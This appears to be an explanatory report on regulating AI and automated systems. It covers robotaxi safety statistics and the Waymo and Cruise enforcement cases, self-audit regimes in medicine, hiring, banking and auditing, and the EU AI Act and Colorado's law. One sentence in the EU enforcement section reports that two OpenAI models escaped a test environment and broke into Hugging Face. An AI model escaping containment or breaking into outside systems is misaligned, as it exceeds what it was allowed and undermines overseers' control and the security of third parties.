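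Suppose a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile and it drives *n* miles. If deaths occur independently, the probability of seeing none is *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, a regulator needs enough miles that a fleet with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

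A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles.

A safe fleet could also fail the test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even at one fifth of the human rate, the chance would be 55%. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion, and after two deaths it would need about 578 million. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it was no worse than the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

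Software updates make this even harder. The calculation assumes that the same driver covers all the miles, but a new release can change how the car behaves. A regulator could treat each release as a new driver and restart the count, but then no company would ever finish. Or it could add up the miles from all releases and assume that an update never makes the car much worse, but that assumption is sometimes false.

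So a regulator cannot demand statistical proof about deaths before deployment, because only large-scale deployment produces enough miles. It can ask for proof about more common events, such as injuries. Using the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 3.9 million miles, which a test fleet could drive. But injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths, because a car might avoid thousands of minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed. This is a good reason to let fleets grow in stages, with a safety case at the start and a regulator who can stop them later. It is also a reason to distrust any claim that a new system has been proved to cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

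### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for some of these comparisons. Waymo says they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo's record includes deaths. In 2025 alone, at least two people died in crashes in which another road user ran into a Waymo.

The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers, examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from its reports to NHTSA and built the human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. They divided crashes into 11 types and looked at crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury.

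Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three outcomes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types. The distance driven was too short to draw conclusions about deaths, since human drivers would on average have been involved in only about 0.6 over the same distance.

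One objection is that the evidence comes from Waymo itself. The company must by law report its crashes, so hiding a serious one would be risky, but it supplies the mileage figure and its employees did the analysis. Outsiders can repeat the calculation from published data, but they cannot easily check every input.

The choice of benchmark also affects how safe Waymo looks. Police never hear about many minor human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even quite small ones, so an analyst who doesn't correct for this will make Waymo look worse than it is. But the human figures include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so they are a lower standard than Britain's "careful and competent" driver. If such a driver had half the benchmark rate of injury crashes at junctions, Waymo's reduction would still be 92%, down from 96%, or 74% at the cautious end of the interval.

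The comparison also ends before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025. It counts only crashes, so it misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause one, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### What happened when regulators had to act

The best-known test of enforcement involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

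Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting regulators. They relied on a video to show what had happened and didn't mention the dragging themselves. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some of the meetings. The DMV maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

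The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because of the danger and the incomplete account. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled 950 of them in November. Its chief executive resigned. In 2024 California's utilities commission fined the company $112,500 and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

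The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits did far more damage. The case also showed how much regulators depended on Cruise for evidence. The car recorded the collision from several angles and sent the data to Cruise, but officials saw only what the company played for them. A duty to report helps only if regulators can get the recordings themselves or punish concealment heavily, as the British offence of withholding safety information is meant to do.

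Waymo's trouble with school buses tested the recall system. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out because the software determined that they were blocking the bus.

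Waymo engineers identified the fault in October, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same month. The company had updated every affected car by 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Because Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, the recall mainly put the fault and the repair on the public record.

The repair seems not to have been enough. Investigators were soon examining new incidents in Austin, Texas, from January 2026. On 9 November 2026, eleven months after the recall, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the update had worked, and found that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Under self-certification, the company that issues an update is also the first to judge whether it has solved the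 problem.

California moved faster that same week, with its DMV barring Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. The order did not apply to Waymo's service on city streets. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones, and had issued a recall in June before resuming. On 5 November three of its cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

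The DMV's authority ends at the state border, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the company had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for freeway lanes.

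The permit gave California an advantage in this case because the DMV could stop the risky part of the service before anyone had a remedy, then require Waymo to show that it had fixed the problem before starting again. A federal recall starts from a defect and depends on a remedy. Nobody had been hurt in the freeway closures, so a regulator that waited for injuries would have had no reason to act.

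## Rules that let firms and systems check themselves

In a self-audit, the regulated firm or the AI system itself checks compliance. American carmakers do this when they certify their own vehicles, and the EU's AI Act lets the makers of many high-risk systems do something similar. Regulators accept self-audits largely because firms know their own systems best and no agency has the staff to test everything.

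A bank can audit itself by having employees test a model that their colleagues built. An employer may have an outside firm test its hiring software, which is still a self-audit in a loose sense because the employer chooses and pays the firm and usually supplies the data. Software can also do the checking, by recording what an AI system does and raising an alarm or stopping the system when it breaks a limit.

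How well a self-audit protects the public depends on who sets the test, who sees the result and what follows a failure. The main American examples differ on all of these points:

| | Who sets the test | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updates to medical devices** | The maker proposes it and the regulator approves it in advance | The maker, whose records the regulator can inspect | The maker may not release the update |
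| **Hiring software in New York City** | The city, which prescribes a calculation | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website | Nothing, under the city's audit law |
| **Statistical models in large banks** | The bank | The bank, and its supervisors if they ask | The bank decides what to correct |
| **Logs of an AI agent's actions** | The firm that runs the agent | The firm, and any auditor or court that asks | The firm decides, unless the log reveals a breach of the law |

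### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to run a new trial on patients.

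The maker of a medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits an infusion pump better than a model that could improve every few months as its maker retrains it on new scans. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes future updates and how the maker will test them. The maker may then release any update that follows the plan without applying again.

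The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. One is the description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects. For example, a hypothetical maker of software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain the model on new X-rays so that it misses fewer cases, and to accept images from another brand of scanner. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes, and all of them must stay within the device's intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to turn its product into a cancer detector.

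The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Most importantly, it fixes the pass marks before anyone has seen the results. For example, the new version might have to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs without raising more false alarms than the old one. The maker must keep its test images separate from its training images, and should generally get them from several different hospitals. It compares each new version with the original as well as the latest one, because small losses of accuracy could otherwise add up over many updates without any single update failing.

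In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol's tests would reveal the risks. For example, retraining on X-rays from adult hospitals might make the software worse on children's X-rays, so the protocol would need to test those separately.

If a new version misses a pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as someone loading the wrong files. That exception is reasonable, but the maker decides whether it applies.

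The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the agency can enforce an approved plan. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

The FDA will also consider plans in which the software installs its own updates, possibly in a different version at each hospital, or continuously as the device receives new data. No person would then review a change before it reached patients. The agency suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go, and advises them to discuss such plans with it before applying.

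### Recalls of AI devices

Recall records show how AI devices in general have fared after clearance, but not whether change plans make them safer. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 with the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled. They had 182 recall events between them, because the researchers counted a recall once for each device it covered and some devices were recalled more than once. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and delays or losses of function caused another 44.

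Seventy-nine of the recall events, or 43.4%, came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% is a share of recall events rather than devices, so a few products with many early recalls could account for much of it. The researchers also estimated that 96.6% of devices went their first year without a recall.

Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of others (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may explain the second result. Public companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to notice a fault. The analysis adjusted for clearance year and medical specialty but not for sales. The link with validation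 is uncertain too, because a maker may have tested its device without publishing the results. A company that recalls a product may also be better at finding faults than one that doesn't.

A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers, although the researchers took them from the FDA's own public records. Ren and Caiani (2026) later reported a similar finding on validation in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They examined 903 devices and found more recalls among those with no information on supporting clinical studies.

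These results matter for change plans because the maker judges each update partly against earlier versions. If nobody tested the original properly, an update can pass every comparison and still be unsafe. Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require trials on patients before clearance or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

### Bias audits of hiring software

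New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose among job applicants or employees seeking promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

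The central calculation is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men. The rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the impact ratio for women is:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of harm to a group. This tool would fail that test, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might still cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

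Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can hide a large disparity. A tool might put equal shares of men and women above the median but give nearly all of the highest scores to men, and an employer that interviews only the top tenth would then interview few women.

Missing data can hide a disparity too. Suppose another 50 applicants never stated their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would fall to 60/250, or 0.24, and the impact ratio to 0.60. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would rise to 110/250, or 0.44, and the ratio to 1.10. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n*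 + *x*).

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this method to all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If the unidentified applicants all belonged to whichever group the auditor was measuring, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same make-up as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Even in the published figures, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

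Some of the audits could not have revealed bias. The law allows an auditor to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had generated the scores with a random-number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The audits vary partly because the law leaves so much to the auditor. Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that under the city's rules, the auditor decides how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

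Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview doesn't have to audit the tool, and outsiders can't check how much weight the employer really gives the score.

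New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could check whether companies complied with the city's AI hiring law, but it did little checking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published a review of the department's work up to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

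The complaints system worked no better. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a seller of these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. An applicant also has little reason to call if the employer never disclosed that software was involved.

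The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including more use of the city's own technology experts. Separately, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Validation inside banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades to estimate things like the chance that a borrower will default. From 2011, US supervisors expected them to follow guidance known as SR 11-7, under which models were generally to be tested by people who had not built them and had no stake in their approval. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than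 $30 billion in assets.

Validators still examine whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, then compare its output with what happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should have defaulted, and if 90 did, the model underestimated the risk. The bank keeps monitoring the model after validation, because a change in the economy or in its customers can make a good model unreliable.

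The agencies want what they call "effective challenge". It requires people with the expertise to find a flaw, the independence to report it, and the standing in the bank to get it corrected. A separate internal audit team checks whether the validators are doing their job, generally without repeating their work. The new guidance also warns of conflicts of interest between the staff who develop models and those who validate them. But it puts less emphasis on formal separation, and treats the rigour of a review as more important than how the bank organises its staff.

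SR 26-2 is also explicitly optional. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor control of the bank's models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The bank therefore sets the test, runs it and decides what to do about the result.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them. As of July 2026, the agencies planned to ask for public comment on both, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

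An agent is hard to validate in the traditional way because it often produces no number to compare with an outcome. It may read a document, look up the bank's policy, query a database and pass its findings to another agent, and it may take different steps the next time. A bank that buys the underlying model may also be unable to see its code or training data. That problem also arises with older models, but it is worse when one purchased model performs dozens of tasks.

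In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe using agents for know-your-customer checks, in which a lender verifies who an applicant is. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days. But the document store still contained an outdated policy, so the agents demanded extra proof from customers who no longer had to provide it. The system also logged each tool use without linking it to the customer's case. Internal auditors found the most serious faults, which staged attacks on the system had not exposed.

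The broken link between logs and cases mattered because an American lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its main reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it considered. When one agent retrieves documents, another interprets them and a third combines the results, recording only the final answer is not enough. Guda and colleagues had to record the messages between agents and attach each one to a case number.

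They also prove mathematically that, with complete records of this kind, an auditor can determine from the case number alone whether a decision satisfied the five controls they defined. The proof doesn't show that the decision was right, since an agent can follow every control and still misjudge a customer. Their account also covers only one system, which they deployed themselves. Even so, it is a good reason to have the surrounding software keep the log, because an agent's own summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

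### AI in financial audits

Companies have long paid outside auditors to check their accounts, and many auditors now use AI for part of the work. In March 2026 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*. The FRC described it as the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator.

Accountants use the tools to match invoices and other documents to the transactions they are testing, to check the arithmetic in financial statements and to summarise meetings. The FRC accepts that an agent can carry out all or part of an audit procedure with appropriate human oversight. According to *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*, in the trade publication GRC Report, the regulator is concerned that accountants may misuse a tool's output, that the output may be poor, or that the work may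 not satisfy auditing standards.

The FRC holds the audit firm and the individual responsible for the audit fully accountable, whatever software they use. This gives them a strong reason to check the tool's work, but they may not be able to check it thoroughly. If an agent matches 10,000 invoices to payments, a partner can recheck only a sample and may miss an error that affects a few unusual transactions.

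### Conflicts of interest and how to limit them

The case for self-audit is strongest where systems change quickly. A firm that built a model usually understands it better than an inspector would, already has the data to test it, and can start at once. If every retrained version of an X-ray model had to wait for a new FDA review, hospitals would keep using the older, worse version. Self-audit also moves much of the cost from taxpayers to the firms that profit from the product.

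The obvious objection is that the firm benefits from passing. It can supply flattering data or hire a lenient auditor, and auditors that often fail their clients will soon lose business. Gerchick and colleagues also warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor tries several datasets or models and reports the one with the best results.

The conflict is worse in industries where other people bear the harm of a firm's mistakes. A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so it has good reason to want honest validation. An employer whose software turns away capable women may never notice, since it can usually fill the job with someone else, and the rejected applicants bear most of the harm. For the same reason, a bank could check its model's default predictions more carefully than it checks whether the model discriminates.

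Defenders of self-audit reply that publication keeps firms honest. It has helped in New York, where outsiders discovered the random scores only because employers had to post their audits. But Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, and some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them in a public archive. Even then, a published ratio does little to help a job applicant when the law doesn't specify which ratios are acceptable.

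Another response is to require that auditors be independent. Local Law 144 already does, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Comptroller's list of possible violations included doubts about independence. A regulator could assign auditors to firms, or inspect the auditors' work as the FRC does with accountants. Several states have debated a similar requirement for outside auditors of frontier developers. These measures would not fix a badly designed test, because even an independent auditor can correctly calculate an impact ratio from data that has no bearing on the employer's applicants.

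Spot checks by the regulator can deter cheating, but only if firms face a real chance of being checked. An employer in New York City can owe up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is only about $5,500. The city's department also chose the 32 companies it reviewed from lists of employers that had already published audits, so a company that published nothing was less likely to be reviewed than one that had tried to comply. The Comptroller recommended that the department start looking for violations without waiting for complaints, but the department declined.

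## Laws that apply across sectors

New York City's audit law covers only hiring software, while the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also covers medical scanners, chatbots and frontier models. Most of the Act sorts AI systems by use. A separate chapter puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, however customers use them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The Parliament and the member states added it during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026.

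### Systems sorted by use

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans the top level. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting images of faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database.

The ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to apps built for the purpose and to general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, even if the provider never wanted its product used this way.

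High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. Some systems are high-risk because they influence decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Others are because they are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as surgical robots.

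At the next level, the Act requires only disclosure. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labeled. The Act imposes almost no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The Act lists eight areas in which decisions are high-risk, including employment, education, policing and border control. In seven of them, the provider does the assessment alone, under a procedure called internal control. The eighth is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a biometrics provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards may assess its own system or hire a notified body, an independent assessor that a government has approved.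 Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

So the maker of hiring software will check its own work in Europe as well, but the European law sets requirements for the software, and New York City's Local Law 144 does not. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment works badly.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. As with the FDA's change control plans, a system that keeps learning after sale does not need one for changes its provider described in advance.

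AI inside regulated products follows a different route, which depends on where Annex I of the European Union's AI Act lists the product's own law. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. Makers of these products must satisfy both the product law and the AI Act, generally in one combined assessment. For example, if a notified body already has to examine a device that reads chest X-rays, it will check the AI requirements at the same time.

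In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and made this route easier. A manufacturer that may assess its own product does not lose that right just because the product contains high-risk AI, provided it applies official standards that also cover the AI requirements. The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". In a lift, software that only shortens waiting times would normally no longer count, but software that stops the doors from closing on someone would still count. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify AI Act duties that it can set aside because a product law already gives equal protection.

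Section B covers vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, and the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to these directly. Instead, when the EU writes new detailed rules under its aviation law, for example, it must take the Act's requirements into account. A self-driving car therefore still needs only type approval, and the Act's requirements on training data or human oversight affect it only if vehicle regulators adopt something similar. This spares carmakers a second regulator, but the protection depends on how soon and how faithfully each industry's regulators update their rules.

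The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendment, quotes the stated reason that applying the AI Act and the machinery law together might lead to overlaps. Machinery makers will still face AI requirements, because the Commission must add them to the machinery law by August 2028, and they must reflect those in the AI Act. This instruction to the Commission is firmer than the one for aircraft.

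### Models and the compute threshold

The Act's duties on models depend first on which models are general-purpose. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it does only one task.

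Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most capable and could do widespread harm, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these extra duties apply to open-source models too, and that the provider must notify the Commission.

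The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. Engineers usually estimate this figure, *C*, from the number of parameters in the model, *N*, and the number of tokens it learned from, *D*. (Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it reads.)

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations while the training algorithm works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about:

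6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the threshold. With the same training data, a model would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model would stay below it, at 6.3 × 10^24.

The estimate can be far too high for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well over the EU's threshold. R1 was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out, even though its base model's training run was only a third of that threshold.

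The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but prefers it because providers can work it out fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. To correct mistakes, the Act lets a provider argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission may also change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

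Fine-tuning needs its own rule because a company that slightly adapts someone else's model could hardly document how the original was made. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 400 billion parameters, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

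### The postponed timetable

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | The first eight bans |
| **2 August 2025** | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| **2 August 2026** | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on models |
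| **2 December 2026** | The ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, and machine-readable marking by older generators of synthetic content |
| **2 December 2027** | Duties on systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| **2 August 2028** | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products |

These dates come from the amendment and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

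The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late, and without them companies have to guess how accurate their systems must be. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the bodies missed both deadlines. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had finished one standard, on quality management, and were still writing the rest.

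Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She regards the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive, and argues that the EU postponed them without fixing them. People who want the protections have a different reason to object, which is that a system sold before the new dates comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could buy hiring software in November 2027 and keep using it for years without its maker having to comply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

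Because of the delay, Europe's rules for frontier models apply but its rules for hiring and credit software do not yet, even though regulators have decades of experience in those areas.

### Enforcement against model providers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from a model's provider, get access to the model to test it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

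The Office's model-evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The amendment also made the Office the only enforcer for most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would normally include ChatGPT. National authorities enforce the rules for the rest, such as a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on someone else's model. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

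The first test came in July 2026, before the powers took effect, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the download site Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. His firm represents such providers, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help a small team learn what companies don't publish.

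On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The threat is credible for a hosted model, but much less so for an open-weight one.

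The known enforcement so far consists of questions and a warning, which is not surprising after four months. It is still unclear whether the Office can test a frontier model well enough to justify a recall that the company contests.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, so states have written their own laws. Colorado's S.B. 24-205, signed in May 2024, came closest to the EU's high-risk rules. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", meaning one about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or access to government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and offer people an appeal.

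The law never took effect in that form. The governor asked for changes when he signed it, and businesses complained about the cost. In August 2025 legislators delayed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change its Grok model's answers, in breach of the constitutional right to free speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, objecting that the law allowed discrimination when a company's aim was to increase diversity.

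Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had decided whether it was constitutional. The new statute, S.B. 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments. Instead, a company must tell people when it uses automated technology that materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the technology's role and give them a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

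This removed the duty at the centre of xAI's complaint, so the law no longer requires anyone to look for bias before using a system. A rejected applicant will still learn that software was involved, which in New York City often depended on whether the employer chose to disclose it. But an individual explanation rarely reveals discrimination, because a woman whom the software rejects can check her own data without being able to see how it treated the other applicants.

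### Safety plans in California, New York and Illinois

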